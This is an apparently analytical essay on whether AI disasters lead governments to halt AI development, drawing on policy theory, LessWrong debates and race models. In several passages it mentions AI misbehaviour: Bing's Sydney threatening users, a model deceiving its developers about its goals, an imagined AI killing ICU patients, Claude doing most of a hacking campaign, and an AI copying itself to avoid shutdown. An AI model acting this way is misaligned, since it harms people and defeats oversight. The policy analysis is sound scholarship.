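# Whether political responses to AI disasters depend on concern that existed beforehand

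## The claim, and how disasters change policy

Companies and states are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each fears that stopping alone would let a rival take the lead. Many people who think this race is dangerous expect governments to stop it only after a disaster. A common view is that a disaster would lead to a halt only if the public, or people in power, were already worried about AI. For decades, political scientists and psychologists have studied how disasters change policy, mostly in the United States and mostly in cases that led to a new law or agency, or to no change. Their theories are the best starting point for working out where earlier worry could matter.

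A halt here means a binding or mutually observed stop to developing more capable AI, and a slowdown means a reduction in the pace of that development. Ordinary regulation does neither by itself, since a company can report incidents, pay for audits and still train its next model on schedule. So although there is plenty of evidence that disasters produce regulation, it is weak evidence that they produce halts.

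Prior concern is worry about a technology's dangers that exists before a given event. Public concern is worry among ordinary citizens, which researchers gauge from surveys, votes and protests. Elite concern is worry among people who can decide or strongly influence policy, such as legislators, officials, leading scientists and heads of companies. Either can exist without the other. Concern also differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people relative to everything else they care about. If most voters tell a pollster that AI frightens them but then vote on rents and wages, concern about AI is widespread but its salience is low.

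### Four versions of the claim

People who say that a disaster needs prepared ground may mean something strong or something quite modest, and others deny it altogether. Four positions are worth separating:

1. Prior concern is necessary for a halt. Where nobody worried beforehand, even a terrible event brings investigations, compensation and perhaps new rules, but no stop.

2. Prior concern changes the size or direction of the response. Governments react to a disaster anywhere, but earlier fears affect how far they go and what they act against.

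3. Prior concern is unnecessary, because disasters create their own. A shocking enough event frightens people who had never given the technology a thought.

4. Prior concern weakens the response. After years of warnings people are used to the danger, and they take the disaster as more of the same.

The claim that prior concern is necessary is the strongest and the easiest to refute, because a single halt in a place without prior concern would disprove it. Places that were already worried, suffered a disaster and carried on would not disprove it, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Different positions can also be true for different outcomes. For example, concern might be necessary for a halt but not for regulation. It might also be the concern of forty officials and scientists that matters, with little public involvement.

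### Kingdon's three streams

The most widely used account of how an event turns into policy comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist. He published it in 1984, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon thought three activities ran separately, as "streams", and could happen in any order: policymakers identifying a problem, officials working out the options, and policymakers choosing one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he was arguing against the view that these happen in sequence and end with policymakers choosing the best option.

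Problems make up one stream. Policymakers attend seriously to few of the many problems they could consider. They learn of problems from indicators such as accident statistics, from feedback on existing programmes, and from focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw public and policymakers' attention to a problem. Kingdon believed that a disaster could push everything else off the agenda. But he also thought that, on a crowded agenda, even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds", which is close to the claim about prior concern.

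Proposals develop slowly, in their own stream. Researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups circulate papers, hold hearings, draft bills and revise one another's ideas. An idea survives if it looks technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, is affordable and has some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. Many proposals are scaled back in the process.

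The politics stream supplies the motive and opportunity to act. It includes the national mood as politicians perceive it, pressure from interest groups, and changes of government or shifts in a legislature's balance of power.

When a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens, and large change is possible for a short time. A disaster typically pushes a problem up the agenda, and then somebody with a ready policy (a drafted law or other worked-out measure, with backers) presents it as the remedy. Politicians who see a reason to act adopt it, but if they hesitate, attention moves on and the window closes unused, as most do.

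Political scientists call someone who connects a problem to a proposed solution a policy entrepreneur. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues list what they need to succeed: a persuasive story about the problem, a solution that exists before anyone draws attention to the problem, and a moment when policymakers will listen. The solution has to exist beforehand because attention shifts within days or weeks, while a serious measure takes years to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only when policymakers know a solution is available.

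On Kingdon's account, earlier concern can matter in each stream, but different people's concern matters in each. Kingdon interviewed people in and around government, so his account largely describes the thinking of elites. Drafting a proposal requires only a small number of worried specialists. Public concern matters mostly in the politics stream, and only if it is salient enough there for politicians to expect reward or punishment. A halt to AI development could therefore follow a disaster that took the public entirely by surprise, provided a small group had already drafted the proposal. Drafting it would be harder than drafting most laws, because it would have to define what development must stop and how rivals could check that it had.

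The model is widely used, but its reliability is uncertain. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. They also doubt whether its terms are precise enough to measure. Once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find that the streams had met.

### What Birkland found after disasters

The political scientist Thomas Birkland made part of this testable. He narrowed the definition of a focusing event to one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated on a place or a community, and known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will draw. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared how much the agenda grew after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear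 accidents, and who joined the debate after each event.

The four fields responded differently to disasters, and much of the difference came from who had organised beforehand. Seismologists and engineers were already organised around earthquakes and used each one to press for research and preparedness. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby, and attention after them went mostly to relief. Environmental groups and oil companies contested policy on oil spills. Congress had been deadlocked over spill legislation for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. After the spill, environmental groups testified more often and named particular spills, while oil companies' representatives testified less and spoke about spills in general. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant left no visible damage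 and had less concrete results, in a field that was already highly polarised.

In the best-known success in this literature, the problem, the legislative proposals and an organised constituency all predated the event. This fits the view that prior concern affects the size of the response. It also fits a narrower explanation, that organisation and legislative groundwork produced the response and general worry added little. The nuclear case suggests that more prior concern does not necessarily lead to a larger response, because years of controversy also organise the other side.

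*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reports that many disasters fail to produce the mobilisation that changes an agenda. It names four things that make an event more powerful: its suddenness, its severity, how people frame the problem behind it, and the institutions that govern the field. Public worry before the event is not among them, although framing surely depends in part on who already had a frame ready. The paper also cites research finding that single events tend not to open policy windows and that experience accumulates over several events. Kingdon had noticed something similar. In his transport interviews, people mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and that year's DC-10 crash in Chicago. An early disaster can create the concern that a later one acts on, which makes it harder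 to distinguish disasters that need prior concern from those that create it.

Public attention to an issue doesn't always lead to policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines "adoption" as the point at which a government chooses one of several competing ideas and formally enacts it, and many issues never get that far. School shootings in the United States are the standard example. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress, which has little power over entertainment or local schools, settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security. There was no attribution, meaning public agreement on what caused the harm. The same could easily happen after an AI disaster, with some people blaming the model, others the company that deployed it, and others the criminal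 who used it.

Birkland later moved away from his first theory, which assumed that a disaster makes its own causes clear and so narrows the debate. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he called that view too mechanical. He argued that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new politics without what Kingdon had called "accompaniment".

His main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hijackers carried simple weapons past airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. The legislation that followed went far beyond screening and doors to cover a wide range of aviation security measures, most of them familiar to specialists for years. The Patriot Act, which widened the powers of police and prosecutors in terrorism cases, took many and perhaps most of its provisions from an existing wish list on the political right.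 The commission to establish what had gone wrong was created more than a year later.

Ready proposals can also push a response in a direction the event didn't justify. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland examined what happened to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which supports states and cities after disasters. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well on September 11. Congress still moved the agency into a new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism was the priority, and Birkland judged that this significantly damaged the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. This is the strongest support in his work for the idea that what people wanted beforehand decides the direction of a response. It suggests that an AI disaster might strengthen whichever agenda was best prepared,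 which could be a halt, but could also be military control of AI or a faster national programme.

### How alarm spreads

A disaster might still create concern that did not exist beforehand. In *Institutional crisis and the policy agenda*, Ansell, Boin and Kuipers write that the standard insight of agenda research is that crises force issues onto the political agenda. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) describe a mechanism by which alarm might grow from small beginnings in *The Social Amplification of Risk*.

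They wanted to explain why events that technical experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public alarm and economic damage, while serious hazards cause hardly any. They borrowed from communications theory the idea that news of an event passes through a series of "stations", among them scientists, government agencies, the media, activist groups, and friends and neighbours. Each station strengthens some signals, weakens others and adds its own interpretations. Amplification happens first as information is passed on, when the volume of coverage, disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and symbolic associations all matter. It happens again when people respond by protesting, avoiding a product or demanding new rules. Those responses have further effects, which spread outwards like ripples. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers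 at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than a quarter.

One part of this framework, signal value, bears directly on prior concern. Paul Slovic, a psychologist and one of the paper's authors, had used the term in earlier work, where he argued that the effects of an accident depend partly on what people think it portends. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may cause a great deal, if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse is coming. Writers on AI call this kind of event a warning shot, meaning one that falls short of the worst outcome but that people take as evidence that worse may follow.

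Existing fear raises an event's signal value. Kasperson and colleagues write that heavy coverage mobilises latent fears and revives memories of earlier failures, and that public disagreement among experts is likely to increase concern about a risk people already fear. But they also give high signal value to events that reveal a previously unknown risk, such as the report that chlorofluorocarbons were depleting the ozone layer. An unfamiliar danger can therefore frighten people who did not fear it before. Slovic's idea supports the view that prior concern enlarges a response, but gives rather little support to the view that a response requires it.

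Experiments on amplification do not settle whether responses depend on prior concern. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe one in which other researchers passed a message along a chain of people and found that this amplified the risk. The topic was already controversial, so the result does not show what happens when people start with no view. The amplification framework is also better at describing than at predicting. Kasperson et al. (1988) called it "fledgling" and hoped that a later theory would explain why some risks amplify and others fade.

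The fading matters for the fourth position, that prior concern weakens the response. Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that the public largely ignored. People grow used to a technology by living with it uneventfully, which is different from growing used to warnings about it, so these examples don't show that years of warnings about AI would dull the reaction to a disaster. Train wrecks cause little stir because trains are familiar, but a nuclear accident in 1979 caused alarm around the world even though people had been warning about nuclear power for years. A better argument for the fourth position comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who described in 1972 how public interest in a problem surges in "alarmed discovery" and then declines as people realise what they would have to give up to solve it. If concern about AI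 rose and subsided in this way before any disaster, people would already know what they would have to give up to stop AI, and opponents of stopping it would have their arguments ready.

### Evidence that would separate the four versions

Two kinds of comparison could help decide between the four positions, which predict different results. The first compares responses to a single event in places where people held different views beforehand. For example, different countries drew different conclusions about nuclear power from the Fukushima accident of 2011. The second compares responses to two similar events in the same field, one before concern had grown and one after.

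| Position on prior concern | Same event, places with different prior concern | Similar events before and after concern grew |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a halt | Any halts occur only in worried places | Only the later event can lead to a halt |
| Changes size or direction | All places respond; worried places go further or choose other targets | Both events bring a response; the later one is larger or differently aimed |
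| Unnecessary | The response follows the harm and the coverage, whatever people thought before | Similar harm brings a similar response |
| Weakens the response | Worried places do less | The later event brings less |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Places where people were already worried usually also have organised campaigners and draft laws, so we can't tell from a strong response there whether the worry, the campaigners or the draft laws produced it. Some countries also lose much more than others by stopping, and accidents differ in how severe they are and how near they happen.

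The argument can also become circular. Birkland concedes that his theory is applied in hindsight, since researchers learn how much attention an event could command only by watching what followed. The same mistake is possible with prior concern, because after a dramatic response it is easy to find people who say that everyone had been worried all along. A survey, a protest or a draft bill from before the event is much better evidence. Such records exist for AI from before the incidents of 2026, but they are thin for many older technologies. Governments have also halted so few technologies that much of the available evidence concerns slowdowns and new rules.

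## What writers on AI expect a disaster to do

Most of the argument about how governments would respond to an AI disaster has taken place on blogs and on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed catastrophic risks from AI for well over a decade. Few of the writers offer data. They reason from past disasters, above all the COVID-19 pandemic, and from guesses about how politicians and the public would see an AI accident.

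### COVID-19 as a practice run

Nate Soares made the best-known pessimistic case in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), when he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. He argued that the pandemic had been a practice run for AI and that governments had failed it. Campaigners against "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more infectious or more deadly, had achieved "approximately nothing", he wrote, even after COVID-19 killed millions and cost trillions. If the world could not agree to ban this research, Soares saw no reason to expect agreement on AI. A ban on the virus research should be easier, because few researchers want to do the experiments and governments often fund them, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe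 is more abstract.

Soares considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might go well with only small and imprecise help from governments, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that the people advising governments on pandemics had been young and new to the work, and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this, but thought that anyone relying on it had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021. The second reason is an argument about elite concern, in which the worry existed in 2020 but too few of the worried people held senior posts.

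Several readers thought Soares had drawn too much from one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one, and suggested the ban on biological weapons as a possible counterexample. Another commenter pointed out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because many states badly wanted the weapons. But these counterexamples may not apply to advanced AI, which many companies and governments want very much. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", as with chemical weapons, human cloning and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

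Fabian Schimpf offered a different defence of governments, arguing that officials had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories because they mostly believed that the virus had jumped from animals to people. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, answered that governments had also neglected investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too. If officials could not take the short step from a virus that may have leaked to one that did, he did not expect them to take the much longer step from a failure by a fairly weak AI to the dangers of a superintelligent one.

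Other AI safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, hoped that a warning shot would change how the leading AI companies behaved, and had never expected it to work through governments. Thomas Larsen put the chance at about 80% that companies would respond by doing more safety work and being more cautious about building stronger systems. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, doubted this and offered to bet on it. Such caution might slow AI development, but would not by itself halt it.

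Assuming a world heading for catastrophe, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave four estimates that he called very rough: a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens, a 50% chance that people worried about AI have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan then makes the difference. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.66%. The last estimate lowers the result most. The first three give a 13% chance that a warning shot happens and a prepared group gets its way, and people would have to develop both the plan and the influence before the event.

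### A company to blame

Four months before Soares's post, the anonymous LessWrong user lc (2022) made the opposite case in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*. lc argued that COVID-19 was a poor comparison because people think of pandemics as natural, and the only failures involved are dull institutional ones. If an AI company killed people, the public, press and politicians would have a culprit, and large technology companies were already unpopular. lc preferred to compare AI with nuclear power. By lc's account, the Three Mile Island accident caused no confirmed deaths, yet activists won rules so heavy that new American reactors became uneconomic. If journalists had been able to pin millions of deaths on one AI company, lc expected "a near shutdown of AI research". lc did not assume that the response would be wise, and thought it would resemble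 the one after September 11, 2001, with a larger security state and a war in the wrong country.

Prior concern mattered more in this example than lc allowed. By lc's own account, anti-nuclear activists had said for years that reactors were unsafe, and nuclear scientists had told them that a meltdown was impossible, so the accident settled an existing argument in the activists' favour. The commenter Bucky listed further differences between the nuclear and pandemic cases. The lobby against nuclear power was probably much bigger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. Rules that limit future growth are easier to pass than measures that cost public money now. And a country can prevent meltdowns at home by banning its own reactors, whatever other countries do. lc agreed that this explained more than the original post had. Bucky's last point is discouraging for anyone hoping for a halt to AI,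 since a national ban would not protect a country from systems built elsewhere.

The argument also depends on whether people attribute the disaster to AI. In a scenario Donald Hobson imagined, a nuclear warhead goes off in a city, and experts disagree about whether the cause was an AI that hacked the control systems, human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is fairly convincing evidence that an AI did it, but the public is unsure, the news has moved on and nobody knows which AI was responsible. lc had assumed a much clearer case, in which a large company releases an AI agent, customers install it in infrastructure or military equipment, and groups of agents openly kill large numbers of people. lc considered this unlikely too, because an AI capable of it could probably kill everyone.

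Bensinger objected that lc sounded too confident. He thought it entirely plausible that a warning shot would delay human-level AI, and just as plausible that it would bring it closer. A frightening event could convince governments and investors that AI is powerful and deserves far more money. Strict rules might slow the most careful developers but not the reckless ones, or a government might take over the work and race ahead itself. Elsewhere, Bensinger supposed that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 with a 1% chance of going well, and estimated how a warning shot in 2023 would change things. He gave an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance that it would make things a lot worse and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better. He described these figures as extremely unreliable.

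Bensinger's reasoning is more useful than his percentages. He argued that a disaster can frighten people quickly, but that they need years to learn which policies would help. If they understand AI badly when the disaster comes, they will choose rules that reflect this, and the rules may last. Bensinger and lc disagreed less than their titles and tone suggest. lc predicted a large response and Bensinger asked whether it would be useful, but lc also doubted that society would handle the underlying problem well.

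### Deciding what an event means

Before anyone can demand a policy, people have to agree on what happened and why it matters. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern argues that they often won't, because a warning shot is a conclusion people draw and cannot be observed directly. Gwern uses the term for events in which nothing terrible happens, since people would call a terrible event a disaster. Anyone who prefers to can therefore dismiss a warning shot as a small bug that engineers will soon fix. Sceptics who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are making a circular promise, because an event counts as a warning shot for them only if it convinces them.

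Gwern discusses "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Because Sydney could not carry out its threats, many people found them funny. They made memes about it and set its words to music. Microsoft adjusted the system, and the behaviour became familiar. Gwern expects the first attempts by AI systems to deceive or manipulate people to look similarly amateurish, since weak systems will make them. People also disagree about near misses such as the Cold War's false alarms, which some consider narrow escapes and others consider proof that nuclear war was never going to happen. After industrial accidents, investigators usually find a series of earlier warnings that staff ignored because nothing bad had followed.

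This argument applies best to harmless incidents. Nobody would laugh at thousands of deaths, but people could still misunderstand what caused them. The founder of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died. It kills several thousand of them, using different methods in different places, and the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. Some people argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive. She thinks people would, by default, respond to an AI disaster with confusion, misattribution or indifference.

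In her view a warning shot works under three conditions:

1. It gives people information that they already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
2. They can recognise this quickly.
3. It points to a suitable next step.

The first condition is close to prior concern but slightly different. People need to know beforehand what a given event would mean, and they could know this without being very worried. Her own example is ChatGPT. She knew enough about linguistics and computing to have firm views on what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation. When one did, she left her job and founded the group a few months later, while millions of other people who saw the same chatbot did nothing of the kind. She writes that she had already done most of the mental work before it appeared.

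Experts can also fail to meet the first condition. She recalls people in AI safety had long said they would want to stop everything if an AI deceived its developers about its goals. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model did something like this, specialists argued about whether it counted, and the opportunity to act passed.

Soares returned to the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that any disaster humanity survives will come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the country urgently needed better AI to defend against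 pandemics, or that a smarter model would have noticed the misuse. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if governments did respond by shutting down the AI race, it would probably be because people were "already starting to worry about superintelligence". This comes close to claiming that a halt requires prior concern.

These writers cite the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Some officials had wanted to topple Iraq's government before September 11, 2001, and they used that day's attacks as an opportunity to do so, although the group responsible was based mainly in Afghanistan. The example supports a narrower claim than the one about people in general starting to worry, because a few officials with an existing aim were enough to set the direction of the response. Birkland found much the same with the security laws of that period. The example also suggests that identifying the cause correctly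 matters less than Hobson feared, since Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A prepared group in government could therefore use an AI accident whose cause was still in dispute.

### Eight criteria and a cyberattack

In 2026, researchers who favour a halt tried to make such predictions more systematic. They proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action, and applied seven of them to several imagined disasters, including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure in which AI carries out much of the attack. They left out the eighth, the availability of a response, because it depends far more on preparation than on the event.

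| Criterion | What it requires | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Probably met; similar attacks have happened without AI |
| Timely | There is still time to act afterwards | Probably met, since capable AI hacking tools already exist |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Met if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | People experience a shared moment | Doubtful; attacks may get worse gradually |
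| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Doubtful without extreme damage or surprising AI skill |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Probably met |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Weak; many would want AI for defence |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed backers | Not assessed |

Past attacks suggest that people react more to disruption than to technical skill. In 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution. Drivers queued and panic-bought petrol,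 and the White House intervened.

Backlash is the criterion that a cyberattack using AI is least likely to meet. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which its own model, Claude, had done most of the work. The company then argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. If a foreign government carried out the attack, people would probably be angry with that government and pay little attention to the technology. The researchers think the public might eventually lose faith in AI defences if serious disruption continued. A pandemic caused with the help of AI would be much more shocking, but harder to trace to AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen might contain no evidence that its maker had consulted an AI. The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

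Nobody has tested these criteria against a set of past disasters, and it isn't clear that an event must meet all of them. Three Mile Island caused alarm without visible damage, so how visceral an event feels may depend partly on what people already feared. Prior concern probably matters most for backlash and for having a response available, and a more dramatic disaster would not necessarily make up for weakness in either.

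### Surprise and preparation

Two of these demands seem to conflict. The eight criteria require an event that people did not expect, while the founder of PauseAI US wants people to know beforehand what the event would mean. It is hard to see how the event could surprise people who had prepared for it.

An accident can surprise two people about equally but change only one person's estimate of the danger from AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be dangerously hard to control. She thinks a certain kind of accident has a 20% chance of happening this year if that is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. Her overall probability for the accident is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, or about 3%, so it would surprise her. If it happens, her estimate that AI is dangerous should rise to 0.02 ÷ 0.029, or about 69%. A man who also starts at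 10%, but gives the accident a 3% chance whether or not AI is dangerous, would be about as surprised. His estimate would stay at 10%, because he sees no connection between the accident and the danger.

So both demands can be met for people who understand the argument but do not yet believe it. They cannot both be met for people who are already convinced, because an accident can hardly change their minds, or for people who have never thought about what an accident would show. Different groups can also each meet one of the demands. Specialists may have predicted an event and prepared a policy, while the event surprises voters and most legislators.

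Some evidence suggests that committed sceptics would be hard to move. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They expected to raise this only to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They would raise it to about 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, even if nobody had died. The deaths may have mattered less to their estimates because they expected governments to react strongly to so many deaths and so reduce the danger. They were also predicting their own reactions to events they had not lived through.

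A disaster might matter politically without changing anybody's estimate of the risk. In a 2017 essay quoted in Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Yudkowsky explained that people need fire alarms because an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else knows it is time to leave, so nobody fears looking foolish. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for human-level AI. If he was wrong, a disaster could affect people who were already worried but had kept quiet or cared more about other things, by drawing their attention to AI and showing them that others agreed. The disaster would need to be prominent to have this effect.

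### Whether anyone needs a disaster

David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the premise that governments will act only after a catastrophe. In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), he argues that people compare AI with the wrong risks. Before most disasters, politicians could wait because their own lives were not clearly at stake, but he argues that a single AI accident could kill everyone, including them. Once they understand this, he expects them to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. He also thinks that job losses could create the political will to stop AI, and that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026. Many people still are not paying attention or do not understand the situation, which he thinks public statements and less harmful incidents can help to fix.

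If Krueger is right, elite concern could bring about a halt without a disaster. It would still be unclear whether a disaster alone could do so. One reader objected that most people form beliefs emotionally and change them after visceral events, seldom after abstract predictions. The objection has less force against an argument about a few hundred powerful people, though they can form beliefs this way too.

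Krueger's main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. Jacob Cannell had used the same history to argue against optimism in his reply to Soares. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the bomb and recruited Albert Einstein to help persuade governments, and the governments that listened hurried to build it. Krueger points out that after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but never agreed on the details. Leaders can evidently grasp a danger without first suffering an accident, but in this case they were more afraid of a rival having the weapon than of the weapon itself.

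Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has written widely on effective altruism, gave a more general reason to expect governments to react. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argued that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. One of his examples is the Y2K bug, the fault that threatened computers at the turn of the millennium. He said forecasters make this mistake because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and because they often confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning about what would happen if nobody acted. A frightening prediction may even lead people to prevent the outcome it describes.

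Readers answered with the First World War, the Titanic and the financial crisis of 2008. Neither set of examples shows how common the bias is, because that would take a representative sample of past predictions, as one reader noted. Years later Schubert made a similar argument about AI, in reply to Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who had imagined a future in which the public forgot serious AI incidents as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert's reply amounts to Slovic's idea of signal value. He argued that people understand oil spills and do not take one as a sign of many more to come, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year.

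Barnett thought events had already confirmed this view by November 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, all while AI was still relatively harmless. He expected regulation to become stricter as systems improved, and he worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules. His evidence shows that governments can respond to a technology without a disaster, but the responses he listed were mild. None stopped a company from training a model, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

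Schubert listed circumstances in which people may still sleepwalk into disaster. The disaster may come too fast, or people may be unsure that it is coming. Voters may care more about immediate problems, the technical problem may be harder than it looked, or conflict may keep the parties from acting together. An AI disaster that fell short of the worst case could remove much of the doubt and make other problems a lower priority. It would do less to resolve conflict, since even a very frightened government may believe that if it stopped alone, a rival would take the lead.

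## Whether a disaster changes the incentive to race

A country that stopped alone could lose its lead and still face the danger from systems built elsewhere. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore cover every country.

A disaster that frightens people can cause a halt only if it also changes what each government wants to do, given what it expects the other to do. Several researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, and they disagree about whether more fear makes a halt more likely.

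### A race in which fear changes nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two governments competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a working AGI.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.
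- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, which Tan expects to be close to zero.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- D is the damage that each player suffers if it is not safe.

The expected payoffs to the leader (L) and the follower (F) are:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to lead whenever L is greater than F. To find the point at which leading and following are equally good, set the two equal. The term (1 − π)D is on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves:

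V = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

Once AGI is worth more than this, each player would rather deploy it than let its rival do so. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change that preference, because a player that doesn't deploy suffers just as much if the rival's system goes wrong.

D does affect whether deployment is worth the risk in itself. L is positive only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π]. When V lies between the two thresholds, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", players rush to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off. A larger D raises only the upper threshold, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

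To illustrate the effect of a warning shot, suppose V is 50, I is 10, S is 0 and π is 0.8, so that players want to lead once AGI is worth more than 12.5. An accident then convinces both governments that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought, which raises D from 100 to 200.

| Payoff to one player | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 10 | −10 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −40 |
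| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Each government is better off by 30 if it leads than if it follows, both before and after the accident. Afterwards, both governments would prefer that nobody deployed, but neither can bring that about alone.

A warning shot can even speed up a player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The added incentive to lead equals D multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities, and Tan calls it the "saviour premium". If a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with 75%, the minimum value of AGI at which it wants to lead falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when D is 100, and to zero when D is 200. At zero, the government would deploy a worthless AGI just to deploy before its rival.

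Tan gives the heads of several AI companies as examples of this thinking, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But the essay is a call to slow down, so distrust of rivals doesn't always make people want a faster race. Someone can also call for a general slowdown while refusing to slow down alone.

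*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports part of Tan's result. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the market is large enough, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

### What the result depends on

Tan assumes two identical players who care only about their expected payoff and would suffer equally in a catastrophe. The first deployment ends the race, and the winner takes nearly everything. The most important assumption is that a player that holds back expects its rival to deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan defends this by arguing that the race is already under way.

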